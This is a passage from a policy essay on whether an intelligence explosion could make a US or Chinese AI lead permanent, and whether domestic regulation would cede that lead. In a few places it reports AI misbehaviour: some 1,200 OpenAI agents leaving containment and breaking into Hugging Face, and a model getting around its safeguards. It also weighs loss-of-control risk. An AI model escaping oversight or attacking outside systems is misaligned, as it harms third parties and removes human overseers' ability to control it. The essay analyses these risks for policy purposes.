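| 17 | 320 | 9.2 | 35 times |

The lag is six months in every row. The formula can't hold for much longer, though, because it would make progress infinite in month 19.

The research group Forethought has tried to estimate how large an explosion would be. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated about a 60 percent chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They assumed that compute stays constant, which makes the forecast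 cautious, but also that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

### When the lag grows too

The lag itself would grow if the follower had fewer chips. Parrack estimates that a Chinese laboratory would need 1.9 times as long as the leader for the same research. If the leader completes its intelligence explosion in 12 months, a follower that starts six months later and takes 1.9 times as long would need about 23 months. It would finish 17 months after the leader, almost triple the original six-month lag.

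The lag could also grow because less knowledge leaks out. In a LessWrong comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argues that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. The reader also thinks it would be easy to stop the AI systems from leaking. That looks doubtful after July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

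A former leader could regain its lead during an intelligence explosion only if its extra chips outweighed the new leader's better AI. In Chan and colleagues' formula, the speed of progress rises with software efficiency to the power of 0.39. If China were ahead, an American laboratory that would be 1.9 times as fast with equally efficient software could catch up as long as Chinese software was less than about 5 times as efficient as its own. A nine-to-one lead in compute might make the laboratory 2.7 times as fast, which would raise the limit to about 13 times.

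At today's pace of software progress, these limits correspond to Chinese leads of about 11 and 17 months. On these numbers, the United States could recover if it were six months behind when the explosion began, but perhaps not if it were 18 months behind.

The limits depend heavily on how strong the feedback is. If the exponent were twice as large, the laboratory in the first case could not recover even from six months behind. If r were below 1, it could eventually catch up from any distance. The calculation also leaves out that the United States could use its extra chips to run more AI researchers and could copy some of what China discovered.

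### What could stop an explosion

A shortage of chips for experiments might stop an intelligence explosion before it got far. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two models. In one, AI researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with frontier models, adding researchers helps little without more chips. The data weren't good enough to settle which is right. If the second model is right, both countries would progress more slowly, especially the one with fewer chips. A compute bottleneck therefore makes a sudden runaway lead less likely but a lead in chips more valuable.

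AI may also be unable to do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which get more AI research out of the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If those tasks are essential, more copies of the same AI don't replace the people who do them.

Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a case in which AI improves only one of two necessary processes. Suppose each process uses one unit of compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Further improvements to that process then save almost no compute. A leader in such a spurt might seem to be gaining a permanent lead shortly before its progress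 stalled.

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, however fast AI systems do the research. Developers could get around this delay by improving an existing model repeatedly or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much those methods can achieve.

Finally, software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation it could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. They report that Erdil and Barnett doubt an explosion would go beyond a tenfold improvement. In the table, a tenfold ceiling would stop the leader in month 11, when it was about four times ahead, and the follower would catch up six months later. A higher ceiling would allow a much larger lead, but the lead would still shrink as the leader approached the ceiling. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to do something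 decisive before then.

### How much AI speeds up research now

AI already does a lot of the work at frontier companies. Anthropic said that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that Anthropic's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. In a survey by the research organization METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about four times for Mythos Preview. None of these figures measures how much faster research has become, because eight times as much code doesn't mean eight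 times as many discoveries, and people may not judge their own productivity accurately.

Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated that the gain since coding agents appeared was about 9 percent per point. If the index rises 14 points a year, research would become 3.3 times as productive after a year at 9 percent per point, and about seven times as productive at 15 percent. Because the 9 percent estimate is rough and they think the effect has been growing, the threshold could be close.

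IFP found conflicting evidence on whether progress had accelerated. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In Epoch's later scores, however, the frontier rose from about 162 points in June to 174 in November, roughly twice its usual speed. This rise covers only five months, and Epoch often revises its scores.

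Even so, leads didn't start lasting longer. During the months that provide the best recent evidence for acceleration, followers kept up easily, at least among American companies.

### From better models to lasting dominance

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination." He thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, in which case a one-month lead could be enough to gain such an advantage. Under Forethought's slower forecasts, followers would have more time to catch up, and what the leader could do with better models before then would matter more.

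Cyberattacks would be the fastest way to use a lead. The leader would not need new factories, but it would need a model that could get into well-defended networks and do enough damage to stop the rival's AI development or disable its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. Much better AI might change that, but the defenders would have AI too, and both attack and defense could speed up.

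Military conquest would take longer, because the leader would have to turn better designs into large numbers of drones and other weapons. It would also face nuclear deterrence. AI might help to find hidden missiles and submarines, but the leader would have to find nearly all of them. If a rival had 300 nuclear warheads and the leader destroyed or intercepted 99 percent of them, three would still reach their targets. A government that wasn't willing to lose three cities would have to be almost certain of complete success, and it couldn't test the plan in advance. The United States didn't face this problem when it first had a monopoly on atomic weapons, and it still didn't achieve dominance.

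A country could also make its lead permanent through economic growth, without attacking its rivals. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), AI and robots do all the work, so a country can use its output to build more workers, and larger economies grow faster. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another and each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the larger starts at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5 percent, the larger would be three times as large as the smaller after five years and 11 times as large after nine. With ordinary growth at equal rates, it would stay twice as large.

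However, smaller countries could trade with one another and grow as a bloc. To outgrow them, the leader would need more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half. But the leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, even though its companies would want to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories are. Forethought considers this the strongest objection and is unsure whether it is fatal.

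Factories also take time to build. In the essay's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and has nine months before its rivals catch up. To own more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double its machines every month. The essay estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can match people in all kinds of work, though a later note says faster doubling is more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

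A country that got far ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so controlling most of the rest would be a huge advantage even after other countries had caught up technologically. This is one of the few proposed ways a temporary lead could last forever, but it is also among the most speculative.

### How large would the lead have to be?

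Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people often confuse having very powerful AI with having AI much more powerful than anyone else's. Suppose AI capability were measured in levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate a world with today's AI, but not a rival at level 29. The rival might have to be as far behind as level 15. If so, a lead of a few months would not be decisive unless an intelligence explosion first turned it into a much larger difference in capability.

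The leader would also have to stay in control of its AI, and an intelligence explosion would make that harder. If the AI escaped human control, no country would have a decisive strategic advantage, so a government that rushed through an explosion to secure a permanent lead could end up without one. The Hugging Face incident makes loss of control more than a theoretical worry.

Furman also argues in his interview with Sweet that the AI race has no finish line and that the United States and China will keep copying each other. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will dominate the AI market forever. But because Furman makes an exception for national security, his argument is much less useful for judging whether a country could win a short, secret contest in cyberspace.

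### Sabotage by rivals

A country that is behind can try to keep the lead from becoming permanent by slowing the leader down, even if it can't catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under their proposal, no country would try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project secretly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and as a last resort bomb its data centers.

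Such threats would probably make a runaway lead harder to achieve, since a data center is difficult to hide and easy to damage. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several weaknesses in relying on them. If the leader used AI to make its networks very secure, only physical attacks would remain, and those could lead to nuclear war. A rival could also attack because it wrongly believed that a data center was training a dangerous model. And as algorithms improved, developers would need fewer chips in one place, so there might no longer be an obvious target.

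Deterrence also works only if rivals notice the danger in time. The Soviet Union could see that the United States had the atomic bomb because the United States had dropped two on Japan. But an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company without any visible change in its products.

### Hidden leads and signs of a growing lead

Companies would use automated researchers internally first, so outsiders could miss much of the acceleration. If progress became ten times as fast, a two-month delay before release, like the one with Mythos Preview, would hide 20 months' worth of progress at today's pace. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between what a company uses and what it releases. A follower that copied public models would then seem to keep up while falling further behind the leader's internal models.

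Outsiders can look for a growing lead in public releases. If the lag between the United States and China, measured in months, grew over several releases, that would be better evidence than a growing gap in points, especially if it appeared on private tests and long tasks. Another sign would be one company staying in front for much longer than the latest completed leads, which lasted 67 to 86 days.

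Companies could detect the change earlier by tracking a few internal figures:

- how much each new model increases research productivity, and whether the gain passes Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent per index point
- whether algorithmic efficiency improves much faster than sixfold a year when compute for experiments is not growing faster
- how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one
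- what share of research AI does without detailed supervision, and which tasks still hold it up
- how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much companies spend running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standardized reports on such measures, because existing rules either don't properly cover the AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what companies must report.

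## Whether regulating AI at home would cede a lasting lead to China

Many opponents of AI regulation in the United States say that it would give the lead to China. Their argument depends largely on the loss being permanent. Congress could repeal a rule that turned out to be too strict, and the damage would be limited if the United States could then regain the lead within a year or two.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly in the belief that the first country to achieve artificial general intelligence would gain "irreversible dominance." *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compared the likely military advantage to that of nuclear weapons.

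The second Trump administration used the race with China as an argument against regulation. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off," as Abiri recounts. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, described "a race to achieve global dominance" and said that companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape." The House of Representatives had already voted to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

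### The pacing debate of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, according to IFP. The debate reached a much larger audience on September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post announcing his resignation had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

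Four days later, Amodei proposed slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States would not lose its lead through a coordinated slowdown. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working at each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with China.

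On September 13, Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules, the Associated Press reported. The next day, he said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took Amodei's side and said that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness.

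Amodei (2026) shares some of the critics' concern about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." But he also asks for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators, limit the use of AI to build its successors, and pace frontier development. He and his critics disagree mostly about how much the United States can slow down before it loses the lead, and how dangerous it would be not to slow down.

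The critics rarely set out their whole argument, but it needs five steps:

1. The rule slows American developers.
2. China does not slow down by as much.
3. The difference is larger than the American lead.
4. The United States cannot undo the loss.
5. The loss is worse than the danger that the rule reduces.

If any of the first four steps is false, the rule does not cede a lasting lead. If each step independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent, though that would still be an alarming chance of losing the lead forever. The chances vary a lot with the type of rule.

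### How much each kind of rule would slow developers

**Reporting rules** would probably slow AI developers very little. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies also report how they divide their compute between research, safety and customers, and that auditors check the figures. A company with thousands of employees can write such reports without delaying its next model, and a rival would learn little from them about how to build one.

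**Testing rules** could shorten the American lead by almost nothing or by a great deal. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants the government to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. The Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Even one year of AI testing could use up the American lead if developers had to stop work during it.

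But a rule that covers only public releases lets a developer keep using the model internally while inspectors test it. The developer loses some income, and Chinese developers have to wait longer to distill the model. Amodei's November proposal is stricter because it would also let the government block training and internal use.

Some testing rules would require a company to convince auditors that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects auditors to give in to pressure and approve such models anyway. The rule would then barely slow companies, but it would also do little to improve safety. If auditors instead refused to approve the models, the delay could last for years.

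The delay from **waiting periods** is easier to estimate. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a much better model before using it to improve later models. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months.

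The delay builds up with each new model, but it doesn't grow enormously, because research continues with the previous model. As a simplified illustration, suppose each model makes research s times as fast as the model before it, and the developer has to wait d months before using it. During the wait, the developer works at 1/s of the possible speed, so it loses d(1 − 1/s) months per generation. With a two-month wait and s = 1.5, the loss is two thirds of a month per generation, or four months over six generations.

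Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. But they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

**Delaying a single training run** sets a developer back even less. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI postponed some training in September after a model got around its safeguards. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay of this kind puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the developer can start the postponed run with better methods.

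**Pauses and strict limits on compute** slow AI development the most. The AI Futures Project describes a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop frontier training while it lasted. The 15 percent cap on capability research that Larsen and Dean propose is milder, but it would still be a large cut for the company in their example, which starts at 64 percent.

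A country can also do more safety research without slowing its frontier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes compute for safety research from its customers instead of from capability research. In the model, the company reaches each level of capability on the same date, while the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. The benefit depends on assumptions about how well safety research works. Serving fewer customers would also leave companies with less money for chips, which could slow them later.

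### Comparing the delays with the American lead

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and recent measurements give similar figures. This table subtracts each estimated delay from that lead, as if China kept to its schedule:

| Rule | Estimated delay | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in training a model | 2 to 3 days | 4 to 8 months |
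| 14-day wait after each new model | 4 weeks | 3 to 7 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | 3.5 to 5 months | From 4.5 months ahead to 1 month behind |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | About a year | 4 to 8 months behind |

The delays for the waiting periods are those until AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

On these figures, neither reporting rules nor a two-week wait would end the American lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days might, if the lead is at the short end of the range. The cap would certainly end it if the rest of the world carried on as before.

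But the comparison is probably too pessimistic for the United States. A follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does, so catching up may take longer than the lag. The lead may also grow during an intelligence explosion, because China has fewer chips. In the earlier example, where a six-month lead grew to 17 months, the longer waiting period would still leave the United States about a year ahead.

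But all the delay estimates come from one group's model. Lifland warns that his estimates are the middle of very wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the waiting period applies to every small improvement from January 2027. The group also favors a much longer slowdown, which gives it some reason to present Amodei's proposals as too weak, although it publishes a version of the model that anyone can experiment with.

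The delay from a waiting period also depends on how much AI speeds up research. If each new model made research only 10 percent faster, a two-month wait for each would set research back by little more than one month over six generations. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have little reason to worry about the delay. One of the critics' better arguments is that in an intelligence explosion, the delay would be longest just when losing the lead was most likely to be permanent, so people who expect one have more reason to worry.

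### What other regulation did to innovation

The forecasts above are about rules that nobody has tried for long. Economists have measured the effects of older regulations, and those effects are often smaller than opponents of regulation suggest.

In France, many labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied whether companies just below this limit avoided growing and so innovated less. The share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below the limit. Using these data in a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss was mostly in small improvements, and the rules did not seem to reduce radical inventions.

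If an AI law slowed American developers by 5.4 percent and China not at all, the United States would lose about two thirds of a month of its lead every year. At that rate, a six-month lead would last about nine years. This estimate treats the law as an ordinary cost of doing business, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a pause, which is meant to slow research.

The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, had larger effects in some markets. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 percent less computing. A group led by Garrett Johnson found that websites initially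 shared data with fewer outside companies, and that Google's relative position improved.

A broad law could therefore harm small AI companies much more than the frontier ones, which can afford lawyers. It might reduce the number of future competitors without much affecting the American lead this year. IFP wants rules that target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, which would spare most small companies. The European law is also weak evidence that regulation explains why Europe is behind in AI, since American internet companies were far ahead of European ones long before 2018.

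Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Abiri writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD," which is an exaggeration, since subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped electric cars. In a review that Abiri cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reached a more modest conclusion, that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage innovation in cleaner technologies.

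Car standards also differ from most proposals to pace AI in that they apply to every car sold in a country, including imports. An American testing rule could similarly apply to a Chinese company that sold its models to American customers, although people could still download open weights. But a limit on how American companies do research would not bind Chinese companies.

### Would China keep going at full speed?

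China already has stricter rules than the United States for releasing AI to the public. Since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing a model on at least 1,000 questions, with at least 90 percent of the answers acceptable. The standard lists risks ranging from undermining the government to discrimination.

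These rules have delayed some products. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but couldn't release it to the general public until the end of August. Yet China's lag behind the United States shrank from 14 months to well under eight while the rules were in force. That is reasonable evidence that a country can require tests before release and still catch up.

The Chinese rules are much less useful as evidence about pacing. They exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public, and their main purpose is to control what people can read. A company that met every requirement could still train a model that escaped its control. Chinese regulation can also push companies toward AI. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that the government's campaign against internet platforms was partly meant to move them into core technologies such as AI.

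So the critics are probably right that China would not slow down much just because the United States did. The AI Futures Project hopes China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe, but gives no strong evidence that it would.

If regulation slowed American developers, China might slow down too, because it would have less to copy, though the effect would take months to appear. If half of China's progress came from American developers, its speed would fall toward half the current rate as it closed the gap.

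A badly designed waiting period could help China instead. The AI Futures Project notes that if developers can use only older models for research, the public may get a new model before its developer can use it for research. The group considers this a benefit because it gives society more time to adapt. But a Chinese laboratory could then use the newest American model for research while American laboratories had to wait. To prevent this, the government would have to delay the public release too, or developers would have to get much better at keeping Chinese laboratories from using their models.

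The United States can also slow China directly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the objection about China partly by supporting three bills, which include stricter chip controls, and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If such measures extended the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the United States could stay ahead even with a 60- to 90-day waiting period. But the measures would take time and might not work, so it would be risky to adopt delays that rely on those extra months before the United States has gained them.

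Leavy also warns that pacing could end American open-weight models. Amodei wants the owner of a model to be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Leavy fears that developing countries would then build everything on Chinese models. This is a fair objection to a rule that covers all models. If the rule covered only frontier models, American companies could still publish weaker ones, though they might find it hard to compete with Chinese open models nearer the frontier.

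### Could the United States undo the loss?

If China took the lead because of an American rule, the United States would still have its researchers and several times as many chips as China. It could probably regain the lead after a delay of some months, unless an intelligence explosion had already begun or China had used its lead to do lasting damage. The fourth step is therefore the weakest part of the critics' argument against reporting rules, short waits and temporary pauses. This step is much stronger when the rule lasts several years, reduces investment in chips or drives researchers out of the field.

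A company that falls behind can change its plans in a day, but a country has to change its law, and Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act. Suppose China is six months from overtaking the United States when the US government notices the danger, and repealing the law takes a year. China would take the lead six months before American developers were free to speed up. The law could also be popular. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from October in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

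Congress could avoid much of this problem by specifying in the law that the rule expires after a year unless renewed, or that an agency may shorten the waiting period if Chinese models come within a few months of American ones. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests limits on risk that the government could loosen if China accelerated. These measures would depend on good information about Chinese models, including unreleased ones. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by years, so the government should leave a margin for error.

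The AI Futures Project, like Parrack, thinks a slowdown could even protect the lead by giving companies time to secure their models against theft. This depends on whether companies would use the time that way.

### Is losing the lead worse than the risk?

A rule could be worth having even if it ceded the lead. If a rule lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of lasting Chinese dominance by 3 points, it would be worthwhile unless Chinese dominance would be more than 3.3 times as bad as the catastrophe.

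Trump and Amodei would disagree about this example even if they agreed completely about China, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If AI catastrophe is a hoax, there is no benefit to justify any loss of speed. If a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, as Amodei fears, a few months of the lead seem like little to give up.

Situational Awareness gives a better reason to care about the lead than prestige or profit, because a country in a close race risks falling behind if it takes time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety, since democracies would need a margin for error during an intelligence explosion. But a lead provides this margin only if the country holding it is willing to use some of it to slow down, rather than always saving it for later. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's reasoning should therefore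 argue about when to slow down rather than whether to. It could make sense to save most of the lead for the most dangerous stage.

Abiri argues that racing does not even make the United States more secure. If new capabilities reach China and others within months, dangerous ones will too, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is a good argument against building dangerous models quickly and releasing them without safeguards. It is weaker against a government that builds such a model, keeps it secure and uses it to fix weaknesses in its own networks before others have a similar model.

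Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he questions whether the American government would still control an AI powerful enough to give it dominance. Without that control, the United States would gain little from being first.

### A rule for one country and an agreement between two

American regulation can delay dangerous AI capabilities only by about the amount of lead the United States can safely give up. After that, China would reach them whatever American companies did. The AI Futures Project estimates that slowing development at home could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

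An agreement that both countries kept would remove the second step of the critics' argument, because China would slow down too. The danger would then be secret cheating, which is harder to detect between countries than inside one. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with wide access to a company's systems would be enough at home. But China could tamper with the hardware or hide whole data centers, so inspectors would need more reliable methods, such as devices that monitor the connections between chips. Those methods aren't ready yet. IFP wants the government and industry to build a data center whose use outsiders can fully verify, and to prepare verification measures through the existing talks with China.

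People who want an agreement with China disagree about what the United States should do first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei would keep developing AI, slow down only as much as the American lead allows, and keep the export controls while talking to China. IFP wants a larger lead, partly because it would give the United States more influence in negotiations.

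If the United States paused first, China might decide to catch up before signing anything, since it would already have the pause it wanted. If the United States tried to get far ahead first, China might see the talks as a way to keep China behind. A limited domestic rule avoids the worst of both problems. It would train the auditors and try out the methods that an agreement would need, and the United States could still threaten to speed up again if China did not join.
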